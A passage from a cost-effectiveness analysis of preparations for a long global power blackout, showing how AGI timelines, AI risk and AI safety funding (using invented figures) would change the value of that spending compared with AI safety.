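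AI could also shorten the period in which preparations matter. Models 1 and 2 assume that the programme stays useful for 25 and 20 years. Suppose AGI arrives in five years and either ruins humanity's future or makes civilisation so capable that a lasting blackout is no longer a serious threat. Radios bought today would then protect the long-term future for only five years, which cuts the ratios to a fifth in model 1 and a quarter in model 2. If AGI arrived in 2042, in line with the earlier of the two dates from the December 2024 survey, the ratios would fall by less. They would not fall at all if AGI left the world as dependent on its grids as before.

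Finally, if AI makes cyberattacks on many grids easier, the chance of global loss rises and preparation becomes more valuable.

| Change since 2021 (invented sizes) | Effect on the ratios in model 2 |
|---|---|
| AI risk is twice as high | Halved |
| AI safety has received $9 billion | Tripled |
| Preparations matter for 5 years instead of 20 | Cut to a quarter |
| AI doubles the chance of global infrastructure loss | Doubled |

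Together, these changes would reduce the ratio for the next dollar only from 20 to 15, but they nearly offset each other because of the particular numbers chosen. With just the shorter period and the higher AI risk, the ratio would be 2.5, and preparation would stop being the better use of money after about $250,000.

A short period would also change which preparations to buy first. Governments could take years to negotiate plans for moving city dwellers, while collecting and distributing instructions for making farm tools could take months. If the whole programme took two years to set up, it would be ready for only three of the five years.
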